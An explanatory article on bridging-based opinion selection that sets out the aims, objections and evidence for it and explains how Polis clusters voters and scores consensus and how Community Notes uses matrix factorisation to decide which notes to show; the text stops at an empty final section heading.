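# Bridging-based selection of opinions in Polis and Community Notes: aims and evidence

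## What bridging is meant to achieve

Bridging means ranking or selecting items by the approval they get from people who usually disagree with each other. Two systems have put it to wide use. Polis is consultation software for finding common ground among a crowd's opinions, and Community Notes is the feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter) that puts corrections under posts.

Bridging can select a different statement from the one that majority voting or engagement-based ranking would. Suppose 1,000 residents are arguing about traffic in their town centre, with 600 in one camp and 400 in the other. All 600 love the statement "Ban cars from the centre", and all 400 hate it. Nobody is excited by a second statement, "Keep delivery lorries out during school hours", but 55% of each camp agree with it, or 550 people in total. Majority voting selects the ban, by 600 approvals to 550. Engagement-based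 ranking, which orders items by predicted clicks, replies, shares or viewing time, very probably selects the ban too, since its supporters will share it and its opponents will argue in the replies. Bridging selects the lorry rule because most people in both camps agree with it.

The simplest bridging score is the lowest approval rate in any camp, which is zero for the ban and 0.55 for the lorry rule. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) uses this score as its bridging rule and compares it with other rules, including a plain count of approvals. The bridging rule and the plain count often select the same opinion. Had 70% of each camp accepted the lorry rule, it would have won the count as well, by 700 to 600. The results differ when a large camp wants something that a smaller camp rejects.

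### Opinions for a decision, corrections for readers

Polis dates from 2012. According to Participedia, a database of public participation projects, its makers designed it in response to the communication problems of the 2009–2010 protests in Iran and of Occupy Wall Street in 2011, and released the code as open source after requests from the Taiwanese government in 2016. A government or civic group invites people to discuss a question. Participants submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. They are anonymous and cannot reply to one another, so they have little opportunity to argue. The software uses only the votes to sort participants into opinion groups and identify statements that all the groups tend to support. These statements then inform a decision made by someone else, such as a ministry drafting a rule. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for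 Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) reports that organisers have used the software in thousands of conversations tied to policy making. Its developers Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues claim in *Polis* (2021) that it has built shared understanding, discouraged trolling and directly affected legislation.

Twitter (now X) launched Community Notes in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, with 1,000 contributors, and renamed it in November 2022. Contributors are ordinary users who sign up to write notes that correct or add context to posts, and to rate one another's notes for helpfulness. According to X, a note appears publicly once enough contributors from different points of view have rated it helpful. X requires agreement between contributors who have sometimes disagreed in their past ratings, and its documentation explicitly rules out majority voting. Displayed notes then reach people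 who never rated anything, and by late 2023 they were reportedly drawing tens of millions of views a day. Meta has since adopted the same condition for its own Community Notes.

Polis and Community Notes need different standards. A Polis statement is an opinion, so it can be useful without being true or false, as long as it shows a decision-maker what rival groups could accept. A note makes a factual claim to strangers, so if it is wrong, approval from both sides makes matters worse.

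### The argument from rewards

The best-known case for bridging comes from Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on the social effects of technology, and Luke Thorburn of King's College London. Their argument starts with how ranking affects writers. A feed has room for only a few of the many items available, so the rule that selects them also determines who gets attention. Ovadya (2022) points out in *Bridging-Based Ranking* that people can turn attention into money, power and status. Writers notice what gets selected and produce more of it. Every ranking rule therefore rewards some kind of behaviour, even if nobody intended it to.

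Ovadya argues that engagement-based ranking too often rewards divisive behaviour. People have good evolutionary reasons to notice when someone says an enemy threatens their family, whether or not it is true. The ranking system counts their attention as engagement and shows the message to more people, so politicians and journalists who want an audience learn to be alarming, while sober work gets less attention. Ovadya does not think the popular alternatives break this cycle. A chronological feed rewards whoever posts most. Letting users choose their ranking system gives readers more control but does little to change what writers gain by being divisive.

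The argument continues that, since any ranking will reward something, its designers should choose what it rewards. Ovadya imagines two articles on immigration, one that leaves readers ranting and another that helps the opposing sides understand each other. Engagement-based ranking favours the first because it keeps people on the site, while bridging favours the second. In a diagram by Ovadya and Thorburn, the top post in a "green" party member's feed comes from outside that party because it is the only post that members of both parties actively liked. They define the goal as more mutual understanding and trust across divides, which makes room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. Bridging-based ranking would give a politician who wanted reach a reason to write for opponents as well as supporters.

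Bridging selects items that both sides already receive well, wherever they come from. This differs from showing people more of what the other side writes. Stray (2021), in *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, warns that such exposure can worsen polarisation under some conditions, and Ovadya makes the same point.

It is unclear whether platforms would lose money by adopting bridging. Thorburn and Ovadya, writing for Nieman Lab in 2023, report that, according to people inside the companies, engagement sometimes drops when a well-meant change is tested and then slowly recovers, but managers usually cancel the test before the recovery.

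The argument for bridging relies on the premise that recommendation algorithms cause division, but researchers disagree about how far they do. Ovadya acknowledges this disagreement, and Stray judges that social media algorithms do not seem to be a primary driver of country-level polarisation. Bridging could still help, since a remedy can work without acting on the original cause, but the dispute suggests keeping expectations modest.

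Approval across groups also does not guarantee mutual understanding. Two hostile groups can both enjoy a cat video or share a prejudice against a third group, and content that appeals to either would score well. Ovadya grants that rankings may have to favour information the public needs over material that is "bridge-building but frivolous". There is less support for a related concern, that the selected statements are just vague enough for everyone to read their own view into them. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found no significant link between ambiguity and cross-group approval in four Polis datasets.

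### Productive conflict, destructive division and affective polarisation

Ovadya and Thorburn want to reduce destructive division. They do not object to productive conflict or aim to make people agree. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri, in *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, take the distinction between destructive and productive conflict from the social psychologist Morton Deutsch, who wrote in 1969 that destructive conflict tends to expand and escalate until it no longer depends on whatever started it. The parties give up persuasion for threats, coercion and deception. Pressure to conform rises within each camp, and conciliatory people lose influence to militant ones.

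Productive, or constructive, conflict can be just as stubborn. The parties may want incompatible things and fight hard for them, but each accepts the other's right to do so. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe calls such opponents adversaries, and calls opponents in destructive conflict enemies. The two camps in the town could argue about cars for ten years and still have a productive conflict. It would become destructive if supporters of the ban came to see drivers as bad people whose opinions on schools and hospitals must also be wrong.

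Researchers mostly track that change through affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other political side rather than disagreement over policy. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri suggest that disagreement on an issue turns into affective polarisation when people can no longer change what they think or say without losing relationships or part of their identity. The standard measure is the feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a group from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 degrees. Advocates of bridging would call it a success if that gap shrank to 40, even if the person's views on tax and immigration stayed the same.

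It is less clear how much good comes from reducing affective polarisation. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) list the harms that scholars associate with it, including political intolerance, lower social trust and difficulty in reaching compromise. They also acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence that it increases support for undemocratic norms or political violence. A smaller thermometer gap may be worth having for its own sake, but it is a poor proxy for violence avoided.

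### The objection from legitimate conflict

In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, a response to an early draft of Ovadya's proposal, Clyde (2022) doubts that a ranking can reduce hostility without also suppressing disagreement. Clyde asks whether climate advocates should soften the news of the changes ahead, which a system that optimises hard for cross-group appeal could push them to do. Clyde argues that such a system would treat dissent as a fault to remove, although extreme positions sometimes move a society forward. Clyde also rejects the comparison with citizens' assemblies, where a cross-section of the public meets for some days with a moderator and experts. Members of an assembly work out an opinion they can defend, whereas readers of a feed see only the items a formula favours, without deliberating.

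Another version of this objection is about power. If a demand needs approval from every camp, a camp that benefits from current arrangements can block any demand to change them. In the town, the 400 can do this simply by continuing to disagree. Hafid and colleagues also warn that selecting for consensus can flatten conflicting preferences and erase minority voices. A score based on the lowest approval in any group gives a minority a veto if it counts as a group, but doesn't protect people scattered thinly through the larger groups.

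Defenders of bridging reply that they want to change the form of conflict, not end it. Stray borrows the peacebuilders' term "conflict transformation" for this aim. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri argue that platforms should not suppress all conflict, which would be authoritarian pacification, or judge which movement is in the right, a power nobody should give a social media company. Ovadya concedes that a heavy-handed version of bridging might stifle necessary activism. As a safeguard, he proposes that representative citizens' assemblies decide what a platform's ranking should reward, and he adds that existing rankings are not neutral either.

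This is a good answer as a statement of aims, but it leaves open what a score does in practice. A score based on approval does not distinguish a post that opponents reject for its insults from one they reject because it asks them to give something up. The harm depends on what happens to low-scoring items. Polis also shows organisers how each group voted, so a demand that only one group supports stays visible. When a note fails on X, the post it addresses stays up unchanged. In a social media feed, though, few people see a low-scoring post, so Clyde's worry is serious there.

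### Four claims and the evidence that bears on them

The case for bridging bundles together four claims:

1. The algorithm finds real cross-group approval. The people whose ratings it combines do disagree on other matters, and their agreement on this item is sincere, neither a fluke of a few votes nor the work of coordinated accounts.
2. What it finds is accurate or useful. A note should be correct and relevant to its post, and a Polis statement should give a decision-maker something to act on.
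3. Showing the item changes what people believe or share.
4. Hostility falls, either because readers warm to the other side or because writers who want reach stop attacking it.

Bridging may achieve one of these aims without achieving the others, so each needs its own evidence. Both sides may sincerely endorse a note that is wrong. A correct note may appear after most readers have already seen the post, and a reader may accept the correction but dislike the other party as much as before.

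Given assumptions about how people rate, mathematical theory can show whether a score computed from their ratings measures approval across groups, and how many colluding raters it would take to fake that approval. Data are needed to test whether real raters behave as assumed.

Randomised experiments are well suited to testing the claims about readers. Researchers show a note or a rearranged feed to a randomly chosen group, then compare what that group believes, shares or answers on the thermometer with the responses of everyone else in the study. Such experiments are much less useful for testing claims about writers. Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to alter the feeds of most of their 9,386 participants over six months, but almost everyone else on those platforms still saw the ordinary ranking, so the people writing the posts had no reason to write differently. The researchers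 expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, partly because it would change writers' incentives, but their design could not test this.

Observational studies examine the systems in use. X publishes the code and data of Community Notes, so outsiders can count how many notes are shown, measure how long they take to appear, see who writes them, and have experts check a sample for accuracy. Cause and effect are harder to establish this way, because a post that attracts a note is often already spreading fast, and such posts soon fade with or without a correction.

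Much of the evidence on Polis consists of case reports, often written by people who built the software or ran the consultation. A careful report can trace a statement from the vote into a draft law, which no survey experiment does, but it can seldom show what the ministry would have decided without Polis.

None of these methods is a good test of the claim that bridging changes what people write. A proper test would need a whole platform to change its ranking and keep the new one until politicians and journalists had noticed that the rewards were different.

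## How Polis finds statements that opposing groups accept

The town-centre example took the two camps as given, but Polis has to find them from the votes. Small and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure. Gelauff's *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) compares the software's source code with the voting records of 119 conversations, which shows how the method behaves in use.

### From votes to opinion groups

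Polis arranges the votes in a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. An agree counts as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. In a large conversation, most cells are empty because people stop voting long before they have seen every statement. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* reports that over 90% of votes are missing when there are thousands of statements. The next steps need a full table, so Polis fills each empty cell with the average of the votes cast on that statement. If 60 people agreed, 20 disagreed and 20 passed, everyone who didn't vote on the statement gets the average, +0.4.

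Polis also drops participants with fewer than seven votes, unless they have voted on every available statement. Their rows would consist almost entirely of averages, so they would bunch together in the middle of the map that the software draws next. Small and colleagues call the number seven "somewhat arbitrary", and it excludes many people. About a quarter of the participants in Gelauff's data cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and only 8.5% are known to have returned for a second.

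The table still has too many columns to picture, because with 128 statements, the median in Gelauff's collection, each participant is a point in a space of 128 dimensions. Principal components analysis (PCA) is a standard way to reduce the number of dimensions while keeping as much of the spread between points as possible. It finds the direction along which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. Polis uses the first two directions as the axes of a flat map. In the town, people who want to ban cars probably also want bike lanes and more expensive parking, so the answers to dozens of statements are correlated, and the first axis would run from the keenest drivers to the keenest cyclists. The analysis doesn't use the wording of the statements, so it works in any language.

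Filling in missing votes with averages distorts the map, because PCA measures everyone's distance from the average. A filled cell adds nothing to that distance, so a person who voted on few statements lands near the centre even if those few votes were all unusual. To correct this, Polis multiplies each participant's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements in the conversation and Cₚ is the number that the participant voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements moves to twice the distance, and someone who voted on all 100 does not move. Small and colleagues found that the ratio without the square root corrected too strongly. The correction also relies on the statements a person has seen being a fair sample of the rest, but they are not, because Polis tends to show people the most divisive statements first.

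Polis then uses k-means clustering to divide the map into opinion groups. The method starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats until nothing changes. For speed, Polis first condenses the participants into 100 small clusters and then groups those. It tries two, three, four and five groups and compares the results by their silhouette score, which is high when participants are close to their own group and far from the others. Polis adopts a new number of groups only after it has scored best four times in a row, so that groups don't keep appearing and vanishing on the screen as votes come in.

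### Scoring the statements

For each group and each statement, Polis estimates the chance that a member of the group agrees:

P(agree) = (1 + agrees in the group) / (2 + votes in the group)

Passes count as votes here, so a pass lowers the estimate as much as a disagree. The extra 1 and 2 stop tiny samples from producing extreme values. With no votes, the estimate is ½, and a single agree raises it to ⅔ rather than 1.

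Polis uses these estimates to describe what is distinctive about a group. A statement's representativeness compares the group with everyone else:

R = P(agree) inside the group / P(agree) outside the group

If R is 3, members are three times as likely to agree as other participants. Polis calculates the same ratio for disagreement, then multiplies each ratio by a test statistic that reflects how much confidence the number of votes allows. This keeps a high ratio based on only a few people's votes from automatically ranking first.

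To find common ground, Polis multiplies the agreement estimates of all the groups together. The product is the group-informed consensus:

Group-informed consensus = P(agree) in group A × P(agree) in group B × … for every group

The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, writes in its documentation page *Group Informed Consensus* that the measure is meant to counter a "tyranny of the majority". Suppose group A has 90 voters, group B has 10, and everyone votes on two statements.

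| | Group A | Group B | Agreement overall | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 85 of 90 agree: 86/92 = 0.93 | 2 of 10 agree: 3/12 = 0.25 | 87% | 0.23 |
| Statement 2 | 63 of 90 agree: 64/92 = 0.70 | 7 of 10 agree: 8/12 = 0.67 | 70% | 0.46 |

Statement 1 has far more agree votes in total, but statement 2 has twice the consensus score. Statement 1 describes group A well, with an R of about 3.7, while statement 2 is typical of neither group. The ten members of B together carry as much weight as the ninety members of A. If one person in B switched from agree to disagree on statement 2, its score would drop by 0.06, while the same switch by one person in A would lower it by less than 0.01.

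Multiplying the groups' agreement rates differs slightly from scoring a statement by its lowest rate in any group, which is the simplest bridging score. The product lets high agreement in one group partly make up for lower agreement in another. For example, a statement with 95% agreement in one group and 50% in another scores about 0.48, while one with 65% in both scores 0.42, even though its lowest rate is higher.

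The scores also can't be compared between conversations. If 80% of every group agrees with a statement, it scores about 0.64 in a conversation with two groups and about 0.33 in one with five, because each additional group multiplies the score by 0.8. A score of 0.5 requires roughly 71% agreement in each of two groups, or 87% in each of five.

The default of ½ can make a statement look like common ground because one group has hardly seen it. If nobody in group B had voted on statement 1, B's estimate would have been 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the statement would have scored 0.467, slightly above statement 2. Anyone who uses the ranking should check how many votes each group cast on each statement.

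Group-informed consensus ranks statements but sets no threshold for acceptance. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, has described a threshold that Taiwan used. With two groups, a statement needed as many supporters as the whole of the larger group plus half of the smaller one. That means 80% of all participants when the groups split 60–40, and 90% when they split 80–20. A statement therefore needed support from at least half of the smaller group, and the threshold rose as that group shrank. In the example above, the threshold would be 95%, which neither statement reaches. The lorry rule, with 55% support in each group, would have fallen far short of its 80% threshold.

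### Choosing the next statement

The median participant in Gelauff's data cast 28 votes in a first session, often in a conversation with hundreds of statements, so a lot depends on which ones the software sends. Polis draws each next statement at random with unequal chances. A statement's chance is its priority divided by the total priority of the statements still available to that person, and the priority is:

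Priority = [P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

P(agree) and P(pass) are the smoothed rates among all participants, and N is the number of votes so far. E, the statement's extremity, is how far from the centre of the map a person would land if they had agreed with this statement and voted on nothing else, so it is large for statements that divide people. The last factor boosts new statements. It equals 9 before anyone has voted, falls to 3 after ten votes and then approaches 1.

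Small and colleagues wanted to use participants' limited patience well. Divisive statements help place a participant on the opinion map, well-liked ones may turn out to be the consensus, and new ones need a chance to be noticed. A statement to which most people respond "pass" serves none of these purposes.

The formula strongly favours statements that already have support. Gelauff calculates that, at equal extremity, a statement with ten agrees gets 121 times the priority of one with ten disagrees, and that the ratio rises to 961 when each has thirty votes. By the same formula, three passes in a row cut a new statement's priority about eightyfold, so if the first three readers find it confusing, people who would have understood it may never see it.

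This bias does limited harm to the search for common ground, because a statement that everybody rejects would not qualify anyway. It does more harm to the report's account of disagreement. A demand that a small group cares about and a large group rejects has a low overall agreement rate, so it gets fewer votes. The report then has less evidence of how strongly the small group feels.

The bias might also make a conversation look more harmonious than it is. In Gelauff's collection, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. But the share is similar among statements with at least one vote (80.2%) and at least fifty (83.6%), which suggests that the bias does not leave a large number of unpopular statements with few votes. People mostly seem to write things that others agree with. A better test is possible because a bug gave all statements the same chance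 of being shown between March 2025 and July 2026, so researchers could compare conversations from that period with others. Gelauff proposes this comparison but has not carried it out.

Small and colleagues deliberately left a reply button out of Polis so that individuals have less opportunity to pull a conversation off topic, and the Taiwanese facilitators who adopted the software wanted to spend less time moderating nested arguments. Leaving out replies also helps the mathematical analysis, because a vote is easier to interpret when the statement stands alone. However, nobody can ask an author what a statement means or suggest a small change. A participant who finds a proposal nearly right can only submit a separate one, in at most 140 characters, which then has to collect its own votes. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, contrasts this with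 LiquidFeedback, where one proposal can refer to another to improve it. Because Polis participants never have to give reasons or respond to anyone else's, the process is closer to an open-ended survey than to a debate.

### How solid are the groups?

Group-informed consensus uses only votes that people cast, but it counts them by group, and the groups come from a map built largely from averages that stand in for missing votes. Small and colleagues describe their handling of these gaps as somewhat ad hoc. Grossi calls missing votes a fundamental challenge for deliberation software, and *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) analyses them formally. Organisers can reduce the problem by keeping the list of statements short. Gelauff found that the median participant voted on 93% of the available statements in conversations with a small, nearly fixed set, compared with 15% in open-ended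 ones.

Two dimensions may also be too few. In Taiwan's Uber consultation, the first axis captured 22% of the variation in votes and the second 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70%. People who agree about Uber and regulation but differ sharply about something else can end up in one group, and the consensus score will then give their disagreement no special protection because it falls within a single group.

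The software compares divisions into two, three, four and five groups, and cannot find just one. It therefore splits even a crowd without any real division into two camps, and agreement between those camps means little because they never disagreed much. Of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff reports the number of groups, 85 ended with two.

The groups Polis reports depend on its earlier clusters as well as on the votes. As new votes arrive, Polis updates its existing map and clusters instead of starting again, which is quick and keeps the display steady. Gelauff took the final votes of 112 conversations and ran the clustering afresh with the other settings unchanged. The number of groups matched what Polis had reported in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9. The random starting point for PCA explains little of the difference, since changing it left the grouping identical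 in 97.8% of trials. Gelauff could not recover the original groups from the exported data because the export leaves out the intermediate steps.

Neither set of groups is the correct one, and Gelauff doesn't claim that either is. But the consensus score is a product over the groups the software finds, so a different grouping can change both the scores and their order. In *Opinion Groups*, the Computational Democracy Project says there is no single right way to detect groups and describes k-means as old, simple and "very limited in the kinds of patterns it can find". The project keeps the method because the results are fairly predictable and easy to interpret.

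*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), a field study that involved the Taiwanese consultation project vTaiwan, criticises k-means for often creating uneven groups or excluding outliers. Its alternative divides the two-dimensional map into wedges with equal numbers of people. This works well for assigning people to discussion tables but seems less suitable for measuring consensus, because a boundary drawn to equalise numbers can split a set of people who agree.

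The choice of method may also affect how well represented participants feel. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which a nationally representative sample saw different summaries of opinion. People felt better represented by a summary made with a method from computational social choice, the study of algorithms for collective decisions, than by the Polis summary.

As a sensible precaution, a convener can rerun the clustering in several ways after voting closes and keep the statements that score well under all of them, which takes little effort. Gelauff also recommends a fresh analysis of the complete data.

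### Seed statements and moderators

Organisers write the first statements because the earliest participants need something to vote on. Gelauff finds a median of 23 of these seed statements per conversation, making up a median of 17.6% of the final list. Seed statements have an advantage over later ones because everyone can see them from the start. Small and colleagues acknowledge that early statements collect a disproportionate share of the votes.

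Seed statements are also more divisive. Disagreement makes up 29.4% of the votes on them, compared with 17.0% for participants' statements. PCA picks up divisive statements with many votes, so the organisers' view of the dispute probably has a large influence on the axes, and therefore on the groups. If an organiser seeds the town's conversation with ten statements about cars and none about rents, the groups will probably be drivers and cyclists.

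Moderators then decide which of the participants' statements stay. About half of the organisers whose setting is on record required approval before a new statement could appear. In the conversations that Gelauff could classify by type, moderators rejected roughly 45% of all submissions, although a few big conversations account for much of that total and the rate in a typical conversation is lower. Participants are not notified of the decisions on their statements.

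This gives moderators a great deal of discretion, and Small and colleagues admit that the system relies on "benevolent moderators". The available evidence on how moderators use this discretion is fairly reassuring. Gelauff compared 1,212 statements that had collected at least ten votes before their removal with others from the same conversations. The removed statements drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement, mostly because voters passed on them more often, and the increase in disagreement was not statistically significant. This is more consistent with moderators removing muddled or irrelevant statements than with them removing unpopular opinions. However, the comparison doesn't cover statements that moderators rejected before anyone could vote on them, where bias would be hardest to detect.

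A smaller distortion comes from the software, which records every author as agreeing with their own statement. Authors usually do agree, but people sometimes submit a view to test it. When Gelauff predicted authors' opinions of their own statements from their other votes, 18.5% of the predictions were that the author disagreed. These predictions are rough, and some must be wrong. One automatic agree vote makes no difference in a group of hundreds, but it can noticeably change a score in a group of ten.

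### Agreement that is too bland to use

A statement can score highly on group-informed consensus because it resolves a dispute or because it avoids one, and the formula does not distinguish between the two. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, the researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write new consensus statements for a conversation held in Bowling Green, Kentucky. The results, such as "we all want a safe, supportive and thriving community", would give a mayor very little to act on. The researchers, several of whom help to maintain Polis, remark that these statements capture the typical tone and style of consensus statements in real conversations.

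Bland statements have a clear meaning, unlike the ambiguous ones discussed earlier, but people give up nothing by agreeing with them. In the Uber consultation, the most widely accepted statements included one that safety is the top priority and another that drivers should carry liability insurance for their passengers. Only the insurance statement was specific enough for a ministry to write into a rule. The same two groups also agreed that regulation should be fair but disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough, so some of the consensus did not extend to specifics.

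The voting buttons make this harder to detect, because Polis records an agree vote as +1 whether the voter means "this is vital" or "I suppose so". Small and colleagues planned to let participants mark a statement as important to them, which would help. Until organisers have that information, they need to ask who would have to do something differently if each top-ranked statement were adopted. They can also add sharper versions of these statements while voting is open and see whether participants still agree.

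### What newer versions change

The Polis code that Gelauff examined in 2026 still projects the votes onto two dimensions with PCA, clusters them with k-means and uses the 2021 priority formula, which took effect again once the bug was gone. Some of the larger changes have come from related platforms. Agora and Voxit (used for Finland's national deployment) now compute their groups with a separate program called Red Dwarf. Agora also lets participants choose the order in which they see statements.

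Polis 2.0 adds an analysis of the statements' meaning. *Polis 2.0 Pipeline*, a notebook by a community developer, runs this analysis on a real conversation. A small language model converts each statement into a list of numbers, so that statements with similar meanings get similar numbers. Other programs then map the statements and cluster them by subject at several levels of detail. These clusters can organise a long report by topic without changing the opinion groups, which are made up of people who vote alike.

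Summaries by language models are a bigger step, because they come between the votes and the person who makes the decision. They save time, since a usable report on a Polis conversation used to take dozens of hours of skilled work. In the 2023 experiments on the Bowling Green data, Claude's topics and summaries broadly matched the researchers' analysis. But one summary reported that a group mostly disagreed with comments about the opioid crisis, without making clear which side of the issue the group was on. Models have improved greatly since then, but a fluent summary can still leave out a minority's position, and a reader who sees only the summary can't detect the omission.

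The researchers also tested whether a language model could predict how a participant would vote on an unseen statement. Its stated confidence closely matched its accuracy, and was at least 90% in most cases. Such predictions could fill the gaps in the vote table much better than averages do. They would be least reliable for people with unusual combinations of opinions, such as a driver who wants the centre closed to cars, and those are often the people who can show where two camps might agree. The researchers reject using predicted votes to replace participants. They propose that participants review the summaries themselves, and that a model rate how well a summary represents each statement, so that a human editor can start with the statements it represents worst.

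## How Community Notes decides which notes to show

Polis scores agreement group by group, but Birdwatch, the pilot that became Community Notes, began with a simple vote. Until 28 February 2022, a note was labelled "helpful" if at least 84% of its ratings were positive. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe this supermajority rule and the bridging algorithm they developed at Twitter to replace it.

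A one-sided group of raters can easily meet a threshold of 84%. Suppose a senator posts a claim about taxes and 25 contributors rate a note disputing it. If 21 of them belong to the opposing party and like the note, it reaches exactly 84%, even if the other four reject it. This can happen without coordination. Most contributors came across notes while using Twitter as usual, so the mix of raters depended on who happened to follow the post's author or the people sharing it. Outside researchers also warned that a coordinated group could exploit the rule. The rule could also reject a note that had support from both parties. If 20 of 25 raters, drawn evenly from both parties, found a note helpful, it would score 80% and miss the threshold.

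### Separating approval from viewpoint

The newer algorithm estimates how much of a note's approval comes from the politics of the people who happened to rate it. It uses matrix factorisation, which explains a table of ratings by a few hidden numbers for each rater and each note. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The current system also has "somewhat helpful", which counts as 0.5. The model predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n like this:

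r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ

- μ is the baseline for all ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) puts it at 0.17 for X's full dataset. This is much lower than the share of helpful ratings (about 60%) because the other terms account for the rest.
- iᵤ is the rater's leniency. It is high for someone who calls nearly every note helpful and low for someone who is hard to please.
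- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Multiplying them gives a positive number if both are on the same side of zero and a negative one if they are on opposite sides. If either is close to zero, viewpoint makes little difference to the prediction.
- iₙ is the note intercept, the part of a note's approval that the other terms do not explain. Community Notes uses it as the helpfulness score.

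A computer starts with near-random factors and adjusts all the model's numbers together until the predictions come close to the actual ratings. It has no information about who is on the left or the right. The fitting places people who have rated the same notes alike close together and people who keep disagreeing far apart. Which side gets positive numbers is arbitrary. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted a version of the model to 212.9 million public ratings and found that its main axis ran between the political left and right.

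Recommender systems use the same kind of equation to predict what each person will like, so they rely on the match between fᵤ and fₙ. Community Notes estimates that match to separate its effect on ratings from the note intercept. The intercept is the same for everyone, and so is the decision to display the note.

### Why an intercept costs more than a viewpoint

The same ratings often have more than one explanation. If ten conservatives like a note, it may be a good note or merely a conservative one. The model chooses between such explanations by finding the numbers that make this total as small as possible:

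Loss = Σ(rᵤₙ − r̂ᵤₙ)² + 0.15 × (iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The first part adds up the squared differences between actual and predicted ratings. The other two parts are penalties that grow as the hidden numbers move away from zero, which discourages extreme estimates when there is little evidence. The penalty for an intercept is five times the penalty for an equally large factor. The model therefore uses viewpoint to explain ratings where it can, and raises the note intercept only when viewpoint does not explain them well.

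A simplified calculation shows how much a note's intercept depends on whether its supporters share a viewpoint. The calculation holds μ at 0.2 and every rater's leniency at zero, and applies the penalty once per note, as Andreou and Sirivianos do. If ten raters with a viewpoint factor of +0.7 all call a note helpful, the loss is lowest when the note has a factor of about 0.81 and an intercept of only 0.23, because the model attributes most of the approval to the raters' shared viewpoint. If five of the ten raters are at −0.7 instead, viewpoint cannot explain why both sides like the note, since any note factor that raises the prediction for one side lowers it for the other. The intercept then rises to about 0.79.

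A note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to be shown, so the second note would qualify and the first would not. If both penalties were 0.03, the first note would have an intercept of about 0.54 and would also qualify, even though only one side supported it.

Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty on intercepts because they cared more about keeping poor notes off Twitter than about showing every good one. They worried that prominent low-quality notes would harm the community and its reputation. The heavier penalty also keeps some useful notes hidden.

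### Thresholds and a worked example

A note is "currently rated helpful" if its intercept is at least 0.40 and "currently rated not helpful" if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between get the label "needs more ratings", and readers don't see them.

The algorithm ignores notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have rated fewer than ten notes, because there is too little information to estimate the numbers it assigns them. After 45 weeks of the pilot, the median note had four ratings, and these minimums left 7,088 of 15,368 notes and 3,261 of 7,544 raters. Andreou and Sirivianos applied the same minimums to data from June 2026 and kept 2.33 million notes and 1.07 million raters.

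The table shows worked examples for two invented notes, with μ = 0.2 and two raters of average leniency (iᵤ = 0), one at +0.7 and the other at −0.7.

| | Note intercept | Viewpoint factor | Prediction for rater at +0.7 | Prediction for rater at −0.7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.56 = 0.81 | 0.2 + 0.05 − 0.56 = −0.31 | Not shown |
| Bridging note | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.07 = 0.72 | 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.07 = 0.58 | Shown |

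Predictions can be negative because the model adds its terms, and the results are not probabilities. The rater at +0.7 likes the partisan note better than the bridging note. If 95% of the raters were at +0.7, the partisan note would also have the higher average prediction, 0.75 compared with 0.71. Its intercept would still be 0.05, so it would stay hidden.

The partisan note would be labeled "needs more ratings", which is misleading because more ratings in the same pattern would not change its score. Most notes on X are never shown. Andreou and Sirivianos put the published share at 10.85%.

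### What the score does not count

X asks for agreement between raters who have disagreed in the past, and the calculation aims to find it. The base model measures how much approval for a note remains after accounting for raters' viewpoints. It does not check whether a majority on each side supports the note.

If many raters at both +0.7 and −0.7 rate a note, and μ and leniency are the same as before, the note's intercept is close to the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus 0.2. The number of raters on each side makes little difference. If 90 people on one side all like a note and 10 people on the other side all reject it, the old rule would accept the note because 90% of raters approve of it. Under the new rule, the two sides' approval rates of 100% and 0% average 50%, so the intercept is about 0.30 and the note stays hidden.

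An average also allows strong support on one side to make up for weak support on the other. A note that 95% of one side and 30% of the other found helpful would score about 0.42, just enough to pass. If raters were more lenient, a note would need a larger share of helpful ratings to pass, because the model deducts their leniency too.

A note can pass this test without any ratings from the other side. In the simplified calculation, ten helpful ratings from people at +0.3 produce an intercept of about 0.55. Because these raters are close to the centre, shared politics explains less of their approval, so the model attributes more of it to the note. However, the system that X runs in 2026 also requires a note's viewpoint factor to be between −0.5 and +0.5, which would block this note because its factor would be about 0.82. The note with 95% and 30% approval would narrowly meet this requirement,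 with a factor of about 0.46.

The formula cannot determine whether the remaining approval reflects accuracy or some other appealing quality, such as a polite tone.

### Does the filter remove bad raters or dissenters?

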